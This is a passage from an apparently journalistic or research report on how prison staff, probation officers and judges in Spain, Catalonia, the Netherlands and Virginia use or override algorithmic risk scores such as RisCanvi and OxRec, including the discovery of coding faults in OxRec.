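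Ana Gordaliza, a social educator at Valdemoro who takes part in board meetings without a vote, says staff often use the table to give "a slightly scientific whitewash" to a decision they have already made. When the board thinks a foreign prisoner is ready for leave, she says, its report leaves out the table and instead describes the prisoner's host and lack of drug problems.

Chaves Pedrón believes that boards do not normally use the table to decide, and fill it in mainly when they have to send a report to the judge. His evidence is thin, because he relies on individual rulings and has no data on how boards work. One of those rulings fits his view. A board had refused a prisoner leave over unpaid compensation despite a "normal" score of 30%, and in 2018 the provincial court of Alicante granted it.

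These accounts are consistent with Civio's findings, because the administration and its staff are talking about boards and Civio counted court rulings. If the staff and administration are right about the boards, the courts' reliance on the table is more worrying. A judge who reads "95%, very high" in the file will naturally assume that the score helped the professionals reach their view, when they may have added it afterwards. If a board supports a foreign prisoner but doesn't mention the table, as Gordaliza describes, the judge may find a maximum score in the attachments with no explanation of why the board set it aside.

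Courts sometimes disregard the risk table. The provincial court of Madrid granted leave to Borja, who was serving 34 years, although the board's report included a bad score. The court noted that he had served the required time, had no record of misconduct and took part in the prison's activities.

First-instance decisions are harder to find in the sources, but Chaves Pedrón quotes one from 2018 by the sentence adjustment court in Villena. The judge let a prisoner travel to Germany to see a seriously ill partner, citing a "very low" result in the table. The judge also mentioned that the prisoner had entered prison voluntarily and had returned from an earlier leave, and that Germany belongs to the EU. The score was one of several reasons, and most of the others did not depend on it.

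The table's factors and weights have not changed since the 1990s. Clemente says the administration should have planned regular evaluations and updates, and that he has heard nothing about the table since. In early 2025 the administration told Civio that no reform was under way, but did not rule one out. That June, Chaves Pedrón described the same ten factors and risk levels. There has been no clear sign since then of a reform, or of a court ruling against the table itself.

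## Do Catalan prison staff and judges check the RisCanvi result?

Staff in Catalan prisons seldom change RisCanvi's risk level, even when they disagree with it. They may still recommend leave for a prisoner with a high risk level. The judge then receives a favourable report with an unchanged high risk level, and has to work out which one the staff believe.

The evidence comes from interviews, so it is better at showing how people handle the risk level than how often they follow it. *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023), the main study, draws on 20 interviews from June to October 2022: three with officials of the prison administration, ten with staff at two prisons (Mas d'Enric and Ponent), three with judges, three with defence lawyers and one with two prosecutors together. Alemán Aróstegui looked for people who knew the procedure well and does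 not present them as a representative sample.

### The procedure on paper

A treatment board cannot approve leave, parole or a change of regime without a current RisCanvi result, and postpones the case if there is none. The official 2019 manual divides the work into four steps.

1. Four professionals collect information from interviews and documents. They are a psychologist, a social worker, an educator and a prison lawyer, known as a jurist.
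2. They enter a short factual note for each item. In the full 43-item version, the psychologist is responsible for 14 items, the jurist for 13, and the educator and the social worker for 8 each.
3. The team meets under the direction of a validator, usually a manager, and decides from the notes whether each risk factor is present. The full version also allows a question mark for doubtful cases.
4. The program calculates a level for each of RisCanvi's five outcomes. The team can correct a level, and the validator confirms that everyone followed the procedure. The result is then valid for six months.

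The manual does not explain when or how to correct a risk level. Officials at the rehabilitation service, which supervises the tool, told Alemán Aróstegui that professional judgement always comes first. They said that a team that disagrees with a level should agree on a reasoned change to the level rather than change the answers.

### The procedure in practice

The meeting in step 3 rarely happens. One of the two validators Alemán Aróstegui interviewed said she rates the items alone because she has no time to do it with the team, though she knows this is wrong. All but one of the other prison staff described the same practice. The exception, a jurist, described meetings where each professional presents the notes and the validator has the last word.

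Without the meeting, validation is a much weaker check. Validators have little direct contact with prisoners, so they cannot easily spot an answer that doesn't fit the person. If a validator has rated all 43 items herself, she is also confirming a result based on her own answers.

According to the validators, staff sometimes copy notes from the previous assessment without updating them, and notes by different professionals can contradict each other. Some notes contain no facts and only repeat the item, for example by stating that the person's offences have become more frequent and serious. Several staff said they don't always interview the prisoner again after the first assessment, so a recent result may be based on old answers. Public descriptions of RisCanvi mention an interview every six months. Some staff also skip the intimate questions needed for the item on sexual behaviour.

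Staff blame the workload, and some told Alemán Aróstegui that they turn out assessments "like churros". A board member in a later study used the same phrase. Many staff also find the items ambiguous. When a prisoner arrives from another prison or module, the new team sometimes changes the notes because it interprets an item differently, even though nothing about the prisoner has changed.

### What the 95% figure counts

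Jordi Camps, head of the Catalan rehabilitation service, told AlgorithmWatch that RisCanvi's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". In July 2021, Pascual reported in El País that, according to Camps, staff change the level in only 1% of cases. The two statements are compatible, since a 1% change rate means 99% agreement, but neither article cites data. It is also unclear whether a case counts as changed when staff alter just one of the five levels.

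By a rough calculation, these figures imply few corrections per validator. Catalan prisons held 7,873 people in November 2021 (Planas Bou, 2021, *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir a qué presos concede*). Two assessments per prisoner make about 15,700 a year, or 157 for each of the roughly 100 validators. If staff changed 5% of the results, each validator would see about eight corrections a year, and if they changed 1%, one or two.

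Camps told Planas Bou that human review is a safeguard that lets staff correct cultural or ethnic bias in the predictions. But all the team members whom Alemán Aróstegui interviewed said that the result sometimes differs from the team's view of the prisoner, and most said that staff seldom or never correct it. The 95% therefore includes some results that staff disagreed with but did not correct, so the small number of corrections is not in itself reassuring.

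The figure can also miss real interventions. One validator said that when she disagrees with a level, she first looks for a change in the notes or ratings that would alter the result, and overrides the level only if she finds none. Two interviewees said that staff sometimes word a note to make a milder rating more likely, and one gave drug use and past misconduct as examples. If the program then returns the level staff wanted, the case looks as if they simply agreed with it. American court officers have adjusted a tool's inputs in the same way.

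Researchers would need to count both changed levels and changed answers, and know the team's own earlier view, to tell whether validators rubber-stamp the result.

### Why staff leave a level they disagree with

The two validators work in different prisons. One regularly corrects levels in both directions. She raises low levels for people convicted of sexual offences so that the prison can put them on intensive treatment programmes, and lowers high levels when static factors weigh too heavily. The other rarely corrects levels, and has only ever raised them. She leaves a high self-harm risk result in place even when the team considers the risk unreal. A prisoner whose high level comes mainly from old convictions might therefore have it lowered in one prison but not in the other.

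Some other staff left the level alone because they thought they had no grounds to change it if the notes and ratings were right. That misunderstands the purpose of a correction, because accurate answers can still produce a misleading level when the formula gives too much weight to the past. Others attached no importance to the level. One educator complained that staff already had enough work and should not spend more time at the computer than in the prison yard.

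A psychologist gave a more worrying reason. She said staff do not know how the algorithm weights the items, so they cannot explain or dispute a risk level. Dribia's later findings about the program's screens support her complaint.

Staff also fear blame. Another educator said that a high level makes him hesitate over leave because, if something goes wrong, people will say, "look how stupid, it came out high and they went ahead". For sexual offences, he said, staff may think the level is too high and still decide not to take the chance. Alemán Aróstegui argues that lowering a level is especially hard because staff must contradict a result that looks scientific and could later be used against them.

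Even so, most staff do not treat the level as decisive. They told Alemán Aróstegui that they can support leave despite a high level if they have a plan to manage the risk. Prison service psychologist Marian Martínez gave Pascual examples such as a shorter leave or an electronic tag. Some staff said they can ignore the level if it does not match their view of the prisoner, in effect overriding it but leaving it on record.

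### Five letters for the judge

Officials at the rehabilitation service told Alemán Aróstegui that reports to the courts should not include the RisCanvi risk level, because judges are not experts and might misread it. In practice, reports usually include it, and judges or prosecutors generally ask for it when it is missing.

The reports rarely explain the result. One jurist said that some simply state "RisCanvi: M-M-A-B-A", and that it would be better to leave the result out. Each letter gives the risk of one outcome as medium (*medio*), high (*alto*) or low (*bajo*). A judge who does not know the order cannot tell whether an A refers to violence after release or to self-harm, and these risks matter very differently when deciding on a weekend at home.

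None of the three judges in the study had received official information about RisCanvi. They had looked it up themselves, and only one knew that staff could correct a risk level.

### What the judges, prosecutors and lawyers said

One of the three judges was a sentence adjustment judge, and the other two heard appeals at the provincial courts of Barcelona and Tarragona. All three considered the RisCanvi level important but not decisive. They said they weigh it with everything else and that the team's report has to support it. They also said a medium or high level does not rule out leave if the report explains how the prison will manage the risk. One appeal judge said a refusal based only on RisCanvi would lack adequate reasons.

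But both appeal judges found it hardest to decide cases where staff made a favourable proposal although the risk level was high. One said that "nothing makes sense" when staff support leave but have not lowered the level, although they could have, and that the level probably has to count whatever the report says. The other said that he decides such cases "a bit blind" and that a high level is hard to overlook. He also mentioned the media attention that would follow if someone reoffended on leave after a high result.

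The sentence adjustment judge looks for signs that the team is convinced by its own proposal. The judge said teams sometimes seem to propose leave only because the prisoner's treatment plan set a date for it, and in those cases the judge refuses. When the risk levels are medium or high, the judge sometimes asks the prison what caused them or how it will manage the risk. The judge also asks for an explanation when a prisoner has already been out several times and still has a high risk level for breach. One appeal judge planned to start requesting the notes and the rating of each item, arguing that a court should treat the result as expert evidence, which needs an expert to interpret it.

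Independent review would involve questions like these. But much depends on the individual judge. When a report omits the RisCanvi result, the other appeal judge assumes that the team had its reasons and does not ask for it.

The two prosecutors trusted the tool more. Their service had taken part in the commission that recommended a risk assessment procedure in 2008, after public alarm over the release of a man convicted of several rapes. It had also received a full presentation of RisCanvi when the tool was introduced. The prosecutors considered RisCanvi more reliable than clinical judgement alone and said that a high risk level is usually a reason for them to oppose leave. If the team disagrees with the level, they expect it to change the level, not just explain its disagreement in the report. They suspect that teams that leave a high level in place are protecting themselves and passing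 the responsibility to someone else.

The three defence lawyers said that judges, influenced by prosecutors, give the risk level more weight than the prison does. One believed that a lawyer can contest the level by using the rest of the report or pointing to the static factors behind it. The other two thought there is little left to argue once the judge accepts the prosecutor's position. One lawyer had asked several times how the prison reached a result, and each time was told that the report already contained all the information.

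Most prisoners cannot help their lawyers with this, because staff do not tell them about RisCanvi. One educator guessed that 90% of prisoners do not know the assessment exists. Many also have no lawyer at the first stage, since representation is compulsory only on appeal.

Other accounts also conflict. The defence lawyer Mireia Balaguer told Planas Bou that the algorithm is very hard to challenge, but that judges give reasons for their decisions and have no "blind faith" in it. Several prison staff told Alemán Aróstegui that the sentence adjustment judge sometimes uses a high risk level to refuse leave and disregards the explanations in the report. She also quotes a 2019 article by Rueda Soriano and Navarro Blasco, who considered such tools useful but had often seen judges and prosecutors take nothing else into account.

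Judges have an interest in describing their decisions as balanced, while lawyers and prison staff are likely to remember the proposals that failed. The three judges are too few to represent all judges in Catalonia, and only one of them decides leave cases at first instance. To find out who is right, researchers would need to compare rulings with the risk levels and proposals in the files.

### The trap

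The staff and the court can each act reasonably and still produce a bad decision. Suppose a prisoner with old convictions for robbery has finished a treatment programme and behaved well on short outings. RisCanvi still gives a high level for violent reoffending, largely because of the convictions. The team thinks the level is too high and proposes three days' leave. Its report describes the prisoner's progress but doesn't correct the level, because the team considers the level unimportant.

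The prosecutor sees the high level, knows that the team could have lowered it, and opposes the leave. The judge can now understand the level in at least three ways:

- The team thinks the level is wrong and did not bother to change it. The judge should then give it little weight.
- The team agrees that the risk is high but believes that it can manage it. The judge should then examine the plan.
- The team has doubts and wants the court to take responsibility. The judge then has good reason to refuse.

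The file looks the same in all three cases. The staff disregarded the score and wrote what they believed, but the court reads the uncorrected score as a warning from them. If the judge refuses leave without asking what the team meant, the judge has decided the case on a score the team never relied on.

Knowing more about RisCanvi can make rubber-stamping worse. The judge and the prosecutors who know that the team can correct the risk level assume the team agrees with any level it leaves unchanged, although many staff don't understand this power or don't use it. A judge who has never heard of corrections has no reason to make that assumption.

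The prosecutors propose that teams lower every level they dispute. This would remove the contradiction, but the level would then repeat the team's opinion, and a judge could no longer use it to test an overly optimistic proposal. It would be less harmful for the team to add a sentence to the report saying, for example, that it considers the level too high because most of the points come from convictions 15 years ago, or that it accepts the level and has planned for the risk. The judge could then check that reason against the file.

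### Treatment boards with 872 decisions a week

The treatment board comes between the team and the judge and could notice such contradictions before the file leaves the prison, but its workload makes that difficult. According to figures obtained for *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (Pedrosa, 2025), Catalan boards made 38,743 decisions on leave and 6,645 on classification, which determines the prisoner's regime, in 2023. That is about 872 decisions a week across 13 prisons and open centres.

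The busiest board, at the Brians 2 prison, made about 131 of these decisions a week. At five minutes each, they would take 11 hours, not counting transfers, treatment plans and other business. Many do not need five minutes, because the same prisoner may come up for leave several times a year. Board members told Pedrosa that they concentrate on the first leave and approve later ones almost automatically.

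The boards changed 13.1% of the teams' classification proposals. About nine in ten changes made the outcome stricter, usually by replacing the open regime with a restricted version of it. Some of these changes may be a formality, since prisoners often spend a short time in the restricted version while staff arrange housing and support. The boards changed almost nothing in the open centres, but the team and the board there discuss cases in the same meeting, so the low figure is not evidence of a lack of discussion.

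The boards decided in the prisoner's favour in 81.4% of leave cases. The share ranged from 62.7% at Ponent to 99.4% at the open centre in Girona. Alemán Aróstegui interviewed staff at Ponent and Mas d'Enric, which had two of the three lowest shares, so staff elsewhere may be less cautious than those she interviewed.

These figures do not show whether the boards follow RisCanvi, because they do not include the risk levels. The recorded reasons for refusal do not show this either, because more than 90% of refusals fall under "treatment reasons", a label that could cover a high risk level, an unpaid debt to the victim or a lack of family support.

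Pedrosa also interviewed 18 board members from nine prisons in 2024. They said the boards rely on the teams' earlier work, seldom examine a unanimous proposal in depth, and debate mainly when the team itself disagrees. One member who had worked in both kinds of prison called the board in an ordinary prison a mere formality. A judge who gives a report extra weight because the board approved it may therefore be relying on very little additional scrutiny.

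Some board members distrusted the RisCanvi results. One said nobody could explain why a level was low, and that staff tended to change very high levels so they would look lower. This account conflicts with the 1% figure and with what most staff told Alemán Aróstegui in 2022. Practice may differ between prisons, or may have changed as the administration pushed for more releases to the open regime. The same board member trusted the results more in prisons where a manager validates them in front of the whole team.

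### How outside control changes the file

The boards answer to both the courts and the prison administration, and Pedrosa's interviews show that they write with both in mind. Board members know what their local judge usually accepts, and some occasionally meet the judge to discuss general criteria. One said that judges now ask for many specific risk scales because they want more certainty that a prisoner is ready to go out. Prisons have also learned to arrange short outings first, which do not need the judge's approval, so they can show the judge a record of safe returns.

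A series of safe returns from outings is better evidence about a prisoner's next leave than a risk level for violent reoffending, and Pedrosa welcomes the better reasoning in the reports. But he objects when judges turn outings into an unwritten requirement that varies from court to court. The demand for more scales may also lead prisons to supply a score mainly to satisfy the court, as with Spain's risk table for leave.

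Contact with the prison can change how a judge decides. One board member recalled a judge who came from a criminal court and was very restrictive about leave at first. The judge became more open after visiting the prison and meeting the prisoners and the teams, which provided something to compare with the written file.

The administration also puts pressure on prisons. Under a plan for 2024 and 2025, it sends them monthly lists of people who should qualify for the open regime, and the prisons must justify why they have not moved them. Board members said that they now approve cases they would not have considered before, and some believed that prisoners were reaching the open regime unprepared. In the past, after a notorious crime, the instruction was to stop releasing people convicted of similar offences. Judges therefore have some reason to question whether a team believes in its proposal.

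Judges and the administration cannot easily see the cases in which a high RisCanvi risk level discouraged a team from making a proposal. Pedrosa points out that the system does not record these cases, and he wants prisons to record which prisoners could legally have progressed and why they did not.

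## Who noticed that the Dutch probation tool was wrong?

No probation officer, prosecutor or judge is on record as having noticed the faults in OxRec, a risk assessment tool that the Dutch probation service used from 2018. The software never produced the percentages its designers intended. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found the faults in 2025 when it examined the program code, and published its findings in February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report on the service's use of algorithms.

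Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service. A judge can use the advice when deciding whether to imprison a defendant or release a prisoner early. The probation service also uses OxRec in the phased release of prisoners, according to *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026). The published figures combine these uses, so they cover many decisions besides sentence adjustment.

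### What OxRec was meant to calculate

Researchers at Oxford University built the tool in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version uses 13 facts about a person, including age, sex, time in detention, past violence, work, income and drug misuse. It estimates the person's chance of reoffending within one year and within two years, then uses cut-offs to assign a risk level.

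| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | under 30% | 30–50% | over 50% |
| Violent offence | under 10% | 10–30% | over 30% |

OxRec is a Cox regression, a method that statisticians first used to estimate how long patients would survive. As with RisCanvi, the software adds up weights, here to a total, W. In the standard form of such a model,

risk = 1 − S^(e^W),

where S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in the period. A higher W therefore means a higher risk.

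Before the launch, the probation service asked the developers to test the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk. The developers lowered everyone's prediction by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights. The tool was also worse at ranking people than it had been in Sweden. Between a person who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for a coin toss.

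### Three faults in the code

The most serious fault was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who were not in prison and the other on prisoners. It therefore underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for everyone else.

The second fault was that the software treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been in prison. These people still got the right formula because of the swap, so correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

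The third fault was a wrong number in the estimate for any offence. Drug misuse should have added 0.571 to the total, but the software added 0.512. By the standard formula, someone whose risk should have been 51% would have been scored at about 49% and rated "medium" instead of "high".

Some of the error came from the service's deliberate choices. The original tool also asked about migration background and severe mental illness. The service dropped migration background to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity. The Dutch version instead gives every person 30.75% of that factor's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The Dutch test data did not record severe mental illness, so the software scores everyone as having none. An officer who had interviewed a client with psychosis had nowhere to enter it, so the score came out too low.

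The service also changed the meaning of 11 of the 13 items. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant paid work, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

### Was it 21%, 6% or a quarter?

To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectorate's staff generated every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each set twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it.

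| Level given by the faulty version | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the risk levels for any offence were wrong, as were about 6% of those for violence. Roughly two thirds of the wrong levels were too low. Estimates for any offence that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and those that were too high by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violence averaged about one point because the two swapped formulas differ less for violence.

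These figures are shares of possible combinations of answers, not of real people. The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it is in practice. Half of the combinations describe women, for instance, although most people who come before criminal courts are men. The share of wrong levels in actual reports could therefore be higher or lower than 21%. The inspectorate also gave no separate figure for prisoners, the figure a sentence adjustment judge would most need.

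In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid wrote that risks were wrongly assessed in "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. That figure does not appear in the full report. It may be a loose rounding of 21%, the error rate for general reoffending. It could also be the share of combinations with at least one wrong level, which must lie between 21%, if every error on violence coincides with an error on general reoffending, and 27%, if none does. Either way, "recommendations" is misleading, because the simulation used no real ones.

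When a member of parliament asked about the figure of a quarter, the state secretary for justice answered with the 21% and the 6% (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*). She attributed both to faults in the software, which is not quite right either, because the simulation also included the effect of the two missing variables.

### How officers met the score

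OxRec was compulsory in probation advice, and officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They gathered information on nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money and addiction. Then they filled in OxRec, saw the result, and went straight to the screen where they entered their own conclusion. The software automatically copied the percentage and the level into the report.

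Officers were supposed to compare the score with a judgement they had already formed. If the two differed, they could adjust their judgement or give reasons for keeping it. But officers entered their conclusion in the software only after it had shown them the score, so there is no record of what they thought beforehand. The inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, meaning that seeing the score first could pull officers' judgement towards it.

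The training also encouraged officers to defer to the tool. An internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin, although other material said that the tool must not replace their judgement. When the tool gave "low" and the officer thought "medium", the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was a point or two below the cut-off and adjusting one's professional judgement accordingly. At the time, the software was wrong by several points on average, so a gap of one or two points was meaningless.

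Probation officers could not easily have noticed that the tool was wrong. Its developers had published the formula and weights, but the probation service's software did not show the weights, so officers could not see which facts had produced a high score. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid also found that the service had not explained the tool well enough for officers to know which people it was less reliable for.

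The inspectorate interviewed five probation officers. They said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some also said that they still had to give full reasons and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to tell which attitude is more common.

Officers' conclusions matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. They departed from it about 9,600 times a year, which suggests that they didn't simply copy the score. Nobody has checked whether they departed more often when the score was wrong. The 22% departure rate is close to the 21% rate of wrong levels, but this isn't evidence that officers caught the errors, because the first figure comes from real cases and the second from hypothetical ones.

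An earlier study at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the inspectorate cites, found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' conclusions. For violence, the score was the strongest factor. The researchers still did not consider the score decisive. Part of the association between the score and officers' conclusions may exist because officers and the tool use some of the same facts.

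For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, officers also use up to three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. The agreement rate for these tools was 82.1%. The inspectorate found no faults in their software, although it does not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when officers use more than one tool. Officers who use these tools get about six months of training and can see the points for each answer, so the higher agreement could reflect better understanding as easily as greater deference.

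The tools define "high" risk differently. On STATIC-99R, it starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while on OxRec it starts at 50% for any offence and 30% for violence. For the sexual-offence tools, officers see only the risk level, not the percentage, so a judge who reads "high" from two tools in one report may not realise that the thresholds differ.

### The score in court

Whenever officers used OxRec, their report gave the percentage and the level, so the results reached the courts. In July 2025, the inspectorate's staff searched the public database of Dutch rulings and found 97 that referred to an OxRec estimate. They also found 65 references to STATIC-99R and 30 to STABLE-2007.

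All 97 rulings cited the estimate for any offence, the one with the larger errors. They gave the level, and in a few cases the percentage, to support the probation service's advice. The simulation did not use real people, so it does not show that about 20 of the rulings, or 21%, contained a wrong level.

The small number of rulings also does not show that judges rarely relied on the score, because Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings and, as in Spain, a search by name misses those that do not mention the tool. The Dutch search did not record how many courts based their decision on the tool's result, unlike Civio's count of Spanish appeal rulings.

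Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid did not investigate how much the score changed the officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. The Dutch case therefore provides no agreement rate for judges, as the 78% figure is for probation officers.

### What seven years of silence can prove

The silence does not prove that judges rubber-stamped the score. A judge could have reviewed every case independently, given the score little weight and reached sound decisions without suspecting a fault in the software. The workers at the American child-welfare hotline did not need to spot the glitch to judge cases well.

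The swap was also nearly impossible to detect from a single file. Suppose the report gave a prisoner a 34% risk when the correct figure was 39%. Both are plausible, and both count as "medium". If the prisoner reoffended, the 34% could still be right, since about a third of people with that risk are expected to reoffend. To find the error, a reader would have had to recalculate the risk from the 13 answers with the published formula, which is a lot to expect of a court with a full list of cases.

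Severe mental illness was different because the file itself contained a clue. A judge who read in the report that the defendant had psychosis could have asked whether the score took account of it, and the answer would have been no. Researchers could therefore use these cases to test whether Dutch judges examined the score.

The direction of the errors may have helped to hide them. Defence lawyers had no reason to challenge a prisoner's score for being too low. People outside prison had a reason to object to a score that was too high, but they would have needed to know how the software worked to recognise the error.

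Human review of individual reports did not work as a check on the tool. Officers disagreed with the score thousands of times a year, but this did not lead anyone to discover that the calculation was wrong. They often do not learn whether the people they assess reoffend, so they could not see that prisoners reoffended more often than predicted. The service could have found out by comparing predictions with outcomes across many cases, but it did not do this regularly after the launch. It also lacked adequate software tests. Checking the tool's score for one prisoner against the published formula would have exposed the swap.

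Outsiders raised concerns about which facts the tool should use, but everyone involved seems to have assumed that the software calculated the result correctly. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The minister for legal protection, Dekker (2020), maintained in answers to parliament that the score reflected social and economic status. The probation service argued that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. That does not settle whether the score discriminates, and the inspectorate later criticised the service for never investigating this.

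### The suspension

The inspectorate warned the directors of the probation service in July 2025. It considered it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible, or to pause the tool if they could not do that quickly. The service corrected the swap that autumn but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers produced about 3,600 scores a month in the meantime. Van Bruggen told parliament that the service could not have paused the tool earlier, because it first had to prepare new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. She did not say whether anyone had warned judges during those months.

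According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), officers still assess risk during the pause, but they use structured professional judgement and, for example, have a colleague check the result. The sexual-offence tools remain in use.

On the government's behalf, Van Bruggen called OxRec a "mirror" for the officer's judgement and, relying on the probation service, said it was not decisive. Officials acknowledged in an internal note written a week before the report came out, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. Both statements can be true, since the advice contains much more than the score. But if the score influenced the advice,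 it could also have influenced the decision.

In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), Coenradie asked the state secretary whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unjustly harsher punishment because of the algorithm, and the state secretary answered no. This is weak evidence that no such cases exist, because nobody had looked for them. Another member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the faults, and got no number. In both sets of answers, the government said that nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards, so nobody can know whether the advice would have been different.

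That is true of any single case, but researchers could still learn from the cases as a group. The service appears to have kept the officers' answers, since the inspectorate believes the service could have used them to retrain the tool. Researchers could recalculate the old scores and, among prisoners whose reports showed "medium", compare those who should have been "high" with the rest. If officers rated the first group as no riskier than the second, the displayed level probably steered the officers.

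The repair allows a second comparison, because from autumn 2025 until the pause, the same answers from a prisoner produced a higher score than before. If officers' own conclusions became stricter at the same time, the score was influencing their judgment as well as reflecting it. Some officers may have heard about the faults by then, which would make the result harder to interpret. When asked whether she would investigate the consequences, Van Bruggen did not announce a study of either kind.

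The probation service plans to bring OxRec back once it has checked all of the software, reviewed it for possible discrimination and made all the improvements. The inspectorate regards OxRec as a high-risk AI system under EU law, which the probation service still disputes. The government expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but by early December there was no clear public sign of that update or that the tool was back in use.

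## Do American sentencing judges and parole boards follow risk scores?

American judges often disregard risk scores when they pass sentence. In Virginia, the state with the most detailed evidence, courts followed fewer than half of a tool's recommendations for a milder sentence. In Pennsylvania, most of the judges in an interview study did not use the state's tool. Researchers know much less about parole boards, whose work is closer to that of a sentence adjustment judge. In Louisiana, a 2024 law bars prisoners from parole unless a tool rates them low risk, so the board cannot disregard a higher rating.

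### A tick on the cover sheet

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences. To keep prison places free for violent offenders, the legislature wanted courts to find alternatives for the lowest-risk quarter of drug and property offenders who would otherwise go to prison or jail (in Virginia, a local sentence of up to a year). The state's sentencing commission built a points-based tool to identify them, and courts began using it statewide in July 2002.

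In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in the risk assessment form after conviction. If the score is below the cut-off, the cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", directly under the sentence range from the state's guidelines. The score is further back in the papers. Judges can ignore the recommendation without giving reasons, because the state does not count this as a departure from the guidelines.

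Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used the cut-off to measure how much the tick affected sentencing. Two defendants one point apart on either side of the cut-off are very similar, but only one gets the tick, so a sudden jump in sentences there must come from the tick. Defendants who narrowly missed it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to a later version of the study puts the difference at 1.75 months, when the average sentence was just under 11 months. Age, race, previous convictions and the guideline sentence did not change suddenly at the cut-off, which suggests that staff did not spoil the comparison by lowering the scores of people they wanted to help.

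The tick therefore influenced sentences but did not determine them. Courts followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative, and gave alternatives to 16% of people without a tick. The gap between these figures exaggerates the tick's influence, because people with low scores usually had other things in their favour. The 6-point jump at the cut-off is a better guide, but it measures something slightly different, because a short jail term in place of prison also counts as an alternative.

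These figures also reflect plea negotiations, not only the judges' own choices. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence had often agreed on the sentence. Prosecutors could see the risk result while they negotiated. A judge who approved such a deal without examining it would have rubber-stamped the deal, whatever the tool had recommended.

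### How judges treated a missing tick

The tool could only recommend leniency. Otherwise the ordinary guideline sentence still applied, so the reform should have reduced the number of people in custody. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the tool with those who were not, before and after its introduction. They found no overall change in how many eligible offenders went to prison or jail, or for how long. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

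Courts apparently treated the missing tick as a warning, although the form contained none. The Catalan appeal judges drew a similar conclusion when prison staff did not correct a high RisCanvi level.

Virginia's separate tool for sexual offences, introduced in 2001, could by contrast only raise the upper limit of the guideline range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Defendants whose scores just reached the threshold for the first increase received sentences about 34% longer than those who just missed it. Yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter overall after the tool was introduced, because judges' greater leniency towards people with low scores outweighed their harsher treatment of people with high scores.

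Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. Several judges told them they felt safer being lenient when they could point to the score as a second opinion. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential campaign. The idea is plausible and fits the bail judges who cited scores to defend unpopular decisions, but the sentencing data cannot confirm a motive. If the hypothesis is right, some judges used the score to justify leniency they already favoured.

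### Leniency towards the young

Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, while having been in prison or jail five or more times adds only 9. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence.

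The tool still raised younger defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which courts followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. The judges may have accepted that young people reoffend more often, but the smaller actual increase shows that they did not simply adopt the score.

According to the appendix, Black defendants received sentences roughly an eighth longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the tool had widened the racial gap statewide. But among the judges who reacted most strongly to the tick, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high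 scores. Judges who often override the tool are therefore using their discretion, but not necessarily fairly.

### No clear fall in reoffending

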